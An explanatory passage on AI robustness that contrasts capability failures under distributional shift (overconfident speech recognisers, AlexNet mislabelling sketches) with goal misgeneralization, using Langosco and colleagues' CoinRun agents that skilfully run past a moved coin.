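A narrow system is most dangerous when it is used outside the conditions it can handle and nobody notices. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems. One of its examples is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones but often remains highly confident. AlexNet made the same kind of error when it confidently labelled a sketched Afghan hound a mop. Amodei and colleagues want systems to do well on unfamiliar inputs where possible, and otherwise to detect that the inputs are unfamiliar and act cautiously or ask a person for help.

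A system can also fail under shift without losing its ability, by using it for the wrong end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the hazards skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

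The cause is the same as with the pictures of stars and moons. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find an object in a maze, then made them choose between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. The agents generally chose the one of the same colour.

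An agent that loses its ability in unfamiliar surroundings tends to make mistakes that people may notice, but one that runs skilfully towards the wrong place looks competent on any test of running and jumping. Making the second agent more robust to new scenery would not correct its goal and could make it better at pursuing the wrong one.

An image classifier's errors can be divided in a similar way, even though it has no goals. When AlexNet labels a sketched tricycle a safety pin, it has failed to recognise the object. When ResNet-50 labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant, it has recognised the skin correctly but used the wrong property to classify the image. More training on sketches might fix the first error without fixing the second, so the two need separate tests.
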